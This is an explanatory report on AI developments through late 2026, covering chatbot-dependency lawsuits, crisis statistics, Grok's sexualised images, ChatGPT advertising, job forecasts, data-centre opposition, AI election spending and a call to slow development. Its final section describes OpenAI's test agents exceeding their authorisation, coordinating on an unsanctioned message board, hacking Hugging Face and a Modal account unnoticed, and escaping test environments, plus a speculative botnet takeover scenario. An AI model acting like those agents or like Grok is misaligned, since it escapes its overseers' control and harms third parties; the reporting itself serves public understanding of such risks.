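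The plaintiffs in the joint proceeding mainly claim that OpenAI fostered dependency through design features including a memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery, and prompts to continue the conversation. Eight state attorneys general made similar charges when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states argue mainly that OpenAI told parents its products were safe when they were not, and they cite the chatbot's flattery as evidence that the company was trying to increase use. Florida had sued in June. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they do not amount to eight separate investigations.

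### Rare events among 800 million people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's users showed signs of crisis. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society worked out what the percentages meant:

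| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users appear in more than one group, so the numbers cannot be added together.

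The estimates are rough, because a detector for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people in every million are planning suicide, and the detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would flag about 1,400 people, more than a third of them by mistake. OpenAI said it had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused the distress, because any group of 800 million people would include many who are suicidal, with or without a chatbot. A US government survey found that about 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan during 2023, though this figure cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly one because it covers a full year and only one country. Some people may also turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress. To find an effect, researchers would have to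 compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, or who used different versions of it.

OpenAI is responsible for how the chatbot answers, whatever brought the person to it. If it answered badly in only 1% of those cases, about 12,000 people a week would get a bad answer when it could do serious harm. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 gave the response it wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. It chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Nobody outside the company can measure that rate. The clinicians who judged some of the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

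### Companionship and loneliness

Chatbots can also help people. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or were at risk of one. Participants either used a purpose-built therapy chatbot for four weeks or waited for access. Among those with depression who used it, symptoms fell by 51% on average, far more than in the waiting group. People who know they are waiting for treatment may improve less than they otherwise would, so the comparison probably overstates the chatbot's benefit somewhat. Because the researchers had trained the chatbot for therapy and watched the conversations for signs of danger, the trial shows that a carefully designed chatbot can help, but it is weak evidence about companion apps.

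Julian De Freitas, who studied the apps' goodbyes, found in separate experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The longest of these experiments lasted a week. A four-week study of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025 found that those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation, but each person chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

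Gallup's survey, the largest recent one of young people, has the same limit. It questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported the results in November 2026. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, yet about 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship.

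A survey like this is good at showing how common companion use is, and its findings make it hard to argue that AI has replaced friendship for most of this generation. It cannot show whether AI friends make people lonely, whether lonely people look for AI friends, or whether something else, such as moving to a new town, leads to both. Together, the studies suggest that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, and that the people who rely on it most are doing worse than others, though researchers have not yet worked out why.

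### Grok's images

Giving users what they ask for can also hurt people who don't use the product. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X found that they could post a photograph of a woman and have Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, edit it to show her in a bikini or less. Grok posted the resulting images, some of which showed children, as public replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It examined a sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million, so the figure for children rests on roughly 100 pictures. It did not see the users' requests and could not tell how many images altered photographs of real people without their consent. The group is not a neutral observer, since X sued it in 2023 and lost. But even if its estimate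 were several times too high, Grok would still have made hundreds of thousands of sexualised images in those 11 days.

On 9 January, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this only made creating unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Governments had acted faster than they usually do over AI. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general and the European Commission followed with their own within two weeks.

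These authorities could move quickly because they mostly used existing laws on illegal content and anyone could see the evidence. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that customers have little reason to punish a company for harm to bystanders, and this episode supports that warning. Many of Grok's customers had asked for the pictures themselves, and the pressure that changed the product came largely from governments and the public.

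### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman said in 2024 that he saw advertising as a last resort for OpenAI. In February 2026 the company began showing adverts to American adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label them, to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, and not to share users' conversations with advertisers. It also said it would not show adverts to users it believed to be under 18, or beside sensitive subjects such as mental health.

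Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned that week and explained why in The New York Times. She worried about adverts beside ChatGPT conversations because people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, believing its only purpose was to answer them. She did not consider advertising immoral and expected OpenAI's first adverts to follow its rules, but thought the revenue would give the company growing reasons to weaken those rules, as she believed Facebook had done with its own.

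Invented numbers can illustrate how adverts change the company's incentive. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent, someone who sends 300 messages leaves it $17 and someone who sends 1,500 leaves it $5. The company wants the subscriber to stay, but gains nothing from longer conversations. If a free user's messages each cost one cent and bring in two cents from adverts, every extra message earns the company a cent. OpenAI says that adverts pay for people who cannot afford a subscription, and that it does not try to maximise the time users spend on its product. Hitzig took the first point seriously and suggested other ways to fund free access, including charging businesses more.

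In the same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of adverts and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking adverts in chatbots. The promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. But adverts are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue too. In August, OpenAI expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, about 3% of its forecast revenue for 2026, so it could still afford to keep its rules if the rules reduced advertising sales.

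## Warnings about jobs, and the campaigns for and against alarm (May 2025 to November 2026)

In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. From 2025 some of them talked more about job losses, a danger people could judge from their own working lives. Other people in the industry called this alarm wrong or self-serving, and some spent heavily to elect politicians who favoured light regulation. Meanwhile, hundreds of American towns and counties began to resist the data centres that AI runs on.

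### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He urged AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

About 7 million Americans, or 4.2% of the labour force, were unemployed at the time. Even the low end of Amodei's range would have meant roughly 10 million more. The forecast about jobs could come true without the one about unemployment, because a graduate who cannot find work at a law firm may take a worse-paid job elsewhere and never appear in the unemployment figures.

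Other executives made similar predictions. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. That month, Jim Farley of Ford, which buys AI rather than selling it, said AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would automate most of the tasks that office workers do at a computer. His prediction was about tasks, and a job can survive if AI takes over many of its tasks but the rest still need a person.

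Amodei repeated his forecast in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He still worried about catastrophe, and the essay also covered AI systems that escape control, biological weapons and governments that use AI to seize power. He rejected the view that AI will inevitably destroy humanity and thought the odds were good if people acted carefully. He also suggested that rich companies might keep paying employees long after their work stopped being economically useful.

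Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was softening his message about jobs by May 2026. Economists who are hopeful about jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total spending on it rises. Suppose AI halves the time a lawyer needs to check a contract, and the price falls by half. Lawyers will have more work if clients then order three times as many checks, but a quarter less if clients order only 50% more.

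In June, Amodei denied in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom". He said he had warned about jobs so that governments and businesses would have time to adapt, and that Anthropic tried to help customers do more with their existing staff. But he saw a decent chance of large and lasting job losses. To slow them down, he proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and insurance that tops up the pay of people who have to take lower-paid jobs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he wrote, the government might need to support much of the workforce through a basic income, paid for by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

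The essay also proposed much stricter safety rules than Anthropic had previously supported. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

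### The case against alarm

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang expected AI to change everyone's job but also to create work, because more productive companies tend to hire. He accused Amodei of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying that. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, sided with Huang. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said his company had seen no evidence that employers were replacing entry-level workers on such a scale.

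In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its favour. That was one of the four explanations people had offered for the extinction warnings in 2023, but it fits the job forecasts less well. The policies Amodei proposed for jobs would not obviously keep small rivals out of the market, and he suggested taxing companies like his own. Mandatory testing could favour large firms, though he proposed it only for models above a threshold of computing power.

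Huang also argued in January 2026 that gloomy talk discourages people from investing in AI, including investment that would make it safer. He had an interest in the matter too, since Nvidia sells the chips for new data centres. The warnings may have slowed adoption, but they did not stop it. A year after Amodei's forecast, most working-age Americans were using the technology.

### What had happened to jobs

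Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, provided some of the strongest evidence against an early collapse in employment. In July 2026 he argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic may have wanted to reassure the public by then, but the finding is more credible because it contradicted the impression Amodei usually gave. It rules out the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, in which unemployment would have reached 10% within a year, but does not refute the forecast as a whole, which runs until May 2030.

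Total unemployment can also hide losses in a small group. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Their employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. This resembles what Amodei predicted for entry-level jobs, though on a much smaller scale. The researchers compared workers within the same firms to allow for general business troubles. But technology companies had hired an unusually large number of young programmers during the pandemic, so some of the decline may be a correction.

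The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in the United States in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, out of 1.2 million announced cuts. That count may be too high, since blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming falling sales. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, many people took them as the start of what Jassy had predicted in June, but he said they were not really driven by AI, at least not yet. The count can also be too low, since a company that stops hiring graduates has no layoffs to announce.

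### How data centres made AI a local issue

A data centre is a warehouse full of computers, and the largest ones use as much electricity as a city. The local utility may have to build power lines and generating capacity to supply it. If those upgrades cost $100 million a year and the utility spreads the bill over a million households, each pays an extra $100 a year, unless regulators make the data centre pay. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the cost of infrastructure improvements falls on "the consumers of the utility". Many sites also use water for cooling, and all of them take up land and employ few people once they are built.

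In 2025 local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data centre projects, worth $156 billion, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes. Developers cancelled 25 projects that year, up from six in 2024. But in Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after the town rejected it.

Resistance then grew quickly. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. Data Center Watch sells detailed versions of its reports, and its totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones that developers may still build, but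 the increase is too large for these limitations to explain.

Local governments imposed moratoriums of their own, often to gain time to write rules on zoning, water and energy. By early November, a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had found more than 300 in force across 45 states (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). The group recorded 73 new ones in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The pace slowed before the election, perhaps partly because the places most opposed to data centres had already acted.

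Amodei argued in his June essay that hostility to data centres was largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. A survey seems to support him, since only 8% of the Americans who opposed data centres lived near one, according to Fortune (2026). But electricity grids cover whole regions, so a data centre can raise the bills of people who live far away. People may also oppose data centres to prevent one from being built near them. Amodei accepted that the complaint about electricity had some basis, since he said AI companies should cover the increases and that Anthropic had promised to do so.

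Some of the opposition also predates the warnings about jobs. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the local votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a fight Black environmental organisers had been waging for years. Wider unease about AI probably helped these campaigns find allies, but their grievances did not depend on it.

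### Two industry networks

The industry's main political tool was the super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national standard. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also aimed to block states' AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

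A rival network, Public First, campaigned for stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Such a condition may still free other donors' money for campaigning. Both networks had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so that they would have allies in Congress whichever party won.

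Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. He ran for Congress in the Democratic primary in June 2026. The two networks spent $21 million to $23 million on his race, depending on the count, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

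After the primaries the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank and was spending mostly on safe seats. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. An endorsement from an unpopular industry can hurt a candidate, so the networks may have held back to protect the candidates they supported as well as to save money.

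The results of some of the most closely watched contests were:

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), including a linked group's spending | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
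| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

The Colorado figure comes from White's (2026) *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the others come from Sataua. White gave a lower figure for the AI industry's spending on Graham, nearly $4.1 million.

Win rates are a poor measure of political influence, though both networks could claim some successes. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that industry super PACs give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards allies and makes the groups look powerful. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. According to Stan (2026)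 in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, which it can use to pressure the next Congress.

The defeats do not show that AI money caused any candidate to lose. Republicans lost heavily across the country, and pro-AI groups had given more to them than to Democrats. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put the totals at $18.5 million and $11 million by late October. Groups also tend to spend most on allies who are already in trouble.

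### What voters decided in November 2026

Candidates mostly talked about data centres and the cost of living, not extinction. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, a Democrat, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about President Trump's data centre plans than about living expenses. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%. Democrats with tough policies on data centres also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the defeated Republican governor of Texas, had also grown more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached.

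When people voted directly on data centres, the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. Such measures usually reach the ballot in places that already have a dispute, so the votes do not represent the whole country. But a national Gallup survey in May had also found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area.

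It is much less clear whether AI changed votes for candidates, partly because pollsters asked different questions:

- Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option.
- An NBC News poll before the election found that 3% considered AI data centres the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).
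- In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, more than half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their decision.

These results are compatible because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue, and someone angry about electricity bills may name "the cost of living" as theirs. The exit polls also give reason to doubt that data centres changed many votes, since most Republicans opposed having one nearby and most of them still voted Republican.

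Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggested that Republicans had turned against data centres too, leaving Democrats less to attack them on. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try a new subject. The climate group Climate Power drew the opposite conclusion from a poll it commissioned, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But voters can trust one party more on an issue without letting it decide their vote, and Climate Power wants politicians to take up the issue.

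Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time of publication had records favourable to AI. This does not show that their records hurt them, because Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres. Testing that would require comparing them with more sceptical Republicans in similarly competitive districts. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that opposition to data centres decided local measures and may have changed the outcome of a few close races, in an election that Republicans would have lost anyway.

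### Selling the replacement of workers

Some critics think the industry created much of this hostility itself. AI companies sell to employers, whose largest possible saving is often on wages, so a sales pitch that attracts managers may frighten their staff. In an unusually blunt example from late 2024, the start-up Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco telling businesses to "Stop Hiring Humans". OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that are better than people at most paid work, a research goal for engineers that salaried workers can see as a threat to their jobs.

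Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". He mentioned the industry's own talk of automating jobs and perhaps killing everyone. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, complained that executives had warned of widespread job losses without explaining how ordinary people would benefit. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said that the warnings had reinforced existing anxieties and that people had long distrusted large technology companies, particularly over social media.

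The timing fits the theory loosely. Executives' job forecasts became prominent in mid-2025, and opposition to data centres spread nationally over the following year. But the building boom, higher electricity bills and better chatbots came in the same period, and any of them could have had the same effect. The industry's message more plausibly reinforced people's hostility than produced it.

Buchanan's focus groups also suggest that friendlier marketing would achieve little. Participants described data centres as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When he explained that data centres support services they already used, such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services worked well enough and asked why anyone needed more. In Michigan, young union members told Mamo they feared spending years and going into debt to learn a trade, only for AI to take the work.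 They would still have to decide whether the training was worth the money even if executives stopped mentioning that possibility.

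## The call to slow down (July to September 2026)

Before September 2026, most of the public argument about AI that year was over jobs and data centres. Then catastrophe became the main subject again, and this time the people giving the warnings also asked for development to slow down. Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the heads of four rival AI companies endorsed slower development. OpenAI had lost control of AI agents during a test two months earlier, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public four days earlier.

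### Agents that attacked the wrong targets

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model it called "even more capable", Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Thousands of these agents cooperated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, exchanging more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They attacked systems that nobody had assigned to them, including those of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models.

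The damage was small. Even Dario Amodei, who used the incident to argue for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), accepted that no one was hurt and that the economic cost was minimal. The agents had also got into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

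The public learned about the attack in stages. Hugging Face reported a breach in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The report's most worrying detail, described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), is that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was going on. If the agents had broken into a company that failed to notice or kept quiet, the public might have waited much longer to hear of it.

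OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another independent safety group. They spent six days at the company and published a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report gives the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods are short compared with the months during which, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had been training models that shared what amounted to a message board. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI detected this only after the attack. METR later said that a thorough investigation would need much more access, including the ability to run the models, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's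 *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

### A resignation with a very large audience

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" and of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities and builds its own successors.

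*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

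His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). If that figure comes from X's view counter, it includes repeat views. Even a fraction of it would be a large audience for a researcher little known outside the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

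Two current Anthropic employees also publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that progress towards one was not clearly on track.

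Hubinger's percentage is a personal judgement that nobody can check. His remark about the missing plan carries more weight because he was responsible for the work and was describing its state. Coxon anticipated the suspicion that such warnings are advertising when he said his fears were not a "marketing stunt". Hubinger's remark fits badly with that theory, because it would be strange for a company to tell investors shortly before a share sale that it doesn't know how to control the later versions of its product.

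### Amodei's argument for pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. By pacing he meant deliberately slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work could keep up. He gave four main reasons:

1. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
2. The Hugging Face incident involved misbehaviour that would be catastrophic in more capable models.
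3. Extra time would now be useful for safety research, which was not true in 2023.
4. If companies coordinate, they can slow down without losing ground to one another.

Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This claim is hard for outsiders to test. He cited accounts from OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but both companies had a reason to impress investors. However, Amodei also asked for the acceleration to be limited, which he didn't need to do if he only wanted to impress them.

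Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents more capable than OpenAI's in the incident, but no worse behaved, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation. The scenario depends on capability growing while behaviour and defences stay much the same. Developers might train the misbehaviour out, or use the same models to repair the weaknesses that agents exploit. However, researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. There is some evidence that the danger is growing, but Amodei's timing is a guess.

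Amodei said that in 2023, the question about slowing down was what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like "performing experiments on bacteria" to learn about human psychology. He wrote that current models offer endless material for research, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

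This argument is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about everything else. The 2023 open letter proposed using a pause to write shared safety rules, which didn't require a deceptive model. Amodei himself added in September that society needs time to decide how to use the technology. Society could have used that time in 2023 too, and might then have had working rules by the summer of 2026.

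To illustrate the argument about commercial loss, suppose two equally matched companies each release a new model every four months. If one waits an extra two months for safety work, its rival has the better product for those two months and takes some of its customers. If they coordinate and both wait, neither falls behind, but both get the revenue from their new models later while still paying their computing bills on the old schedule. Altman was more open about this cost than Amodei, writing on X that safety measures "have significant costs" and that pacing would be well worth them.

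### Three steps, one of them binding

Amodei's plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | What it involves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside inspectors get continuous, employee-like access to each frontier company | A decision by each company, and eventually a law |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Government support, since some agreements would be legally difficult |
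| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | A way to verify that each side complies |

Anthropic committed immediately to only one measure, the embedded evaluators, and called on governments to require them at other companies. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products.

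Inspectors with this access might have found OpenAI's message board before its agents attacked anyone. But inspection alone does not slow a company down. Amodei presented it as the way to verify promises about pace, and as of 12 September Anthropic had made no numerical promise about its own.

Competition law makes coordination difficult because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production. An agreement to delay better models could look like a cartel, even if its purpose was safety.

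ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of ambition that Amodei set out for global agreements. He thought governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison is weak on verification, because satellites could count missile silos, but nobody outside a laboratory can see how quickly its models are improving their successors.

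### Four executives in nine hours

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time and that Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

| Executive | Position | Commitment that day |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the growth of capabilities | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None in his post |
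| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the "details need working through" | None in his post |

Two of the four therefore agreed with a principle without promising to do anything, much as executives had when they signed the extinction statement in 2023. Musk's support most surprised Berkowitz (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. However, Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. Berkowitz also noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was a major customer for Musk's data centres.

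Earlier that week, before the essay came out, Altman had told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work. Days before Amodei published, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would back international methods for deciding when to slow or halt AI development, and accepted that its models might improve more slowly as a result. He also wanted mandatory national safety requirements and shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI.

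ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves. Zuckerberg's opposition matters for Amodei's argument about commercial loss, because companies that slow down together can still lose customers to one that does not. How much they lose depends on how close that company is to the frontier.

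The executives may also have had political reasons for speaking. Congressional elections were less than two months away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to act on AI, and Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Political pressure is a better explanation than the Hugging Face incident for why the executives spoke in the same week, because they had known about the incident since July. It does not explain why Altman and Amodei had begun to worry. In August, weeks before Coxon's posts caused the public outcry, OpenAI had said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity risks.

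### Two plans to sell shares

Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. In an interview recorded the day before Amodei's essay appeared, he told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". He thought OpenAI needed to stay free to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

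In June, before the Hugging Face incident, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards postponing the sale until 2027. One of its main considerations was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. War with Iran had also unsettled the markets, and OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic. Safety therefore cannot be why OpenAI first considered a delay, though it may have been a reason not to change course again. Altman's point about shareholders is sound whatever prompted it.

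Anthropic did not postpone its own public offering. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, becoming the first major AI laboratory to go public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said there was a "gigantic difference" between a future in which people are obsessed with safety and one in which they pay it little attention.

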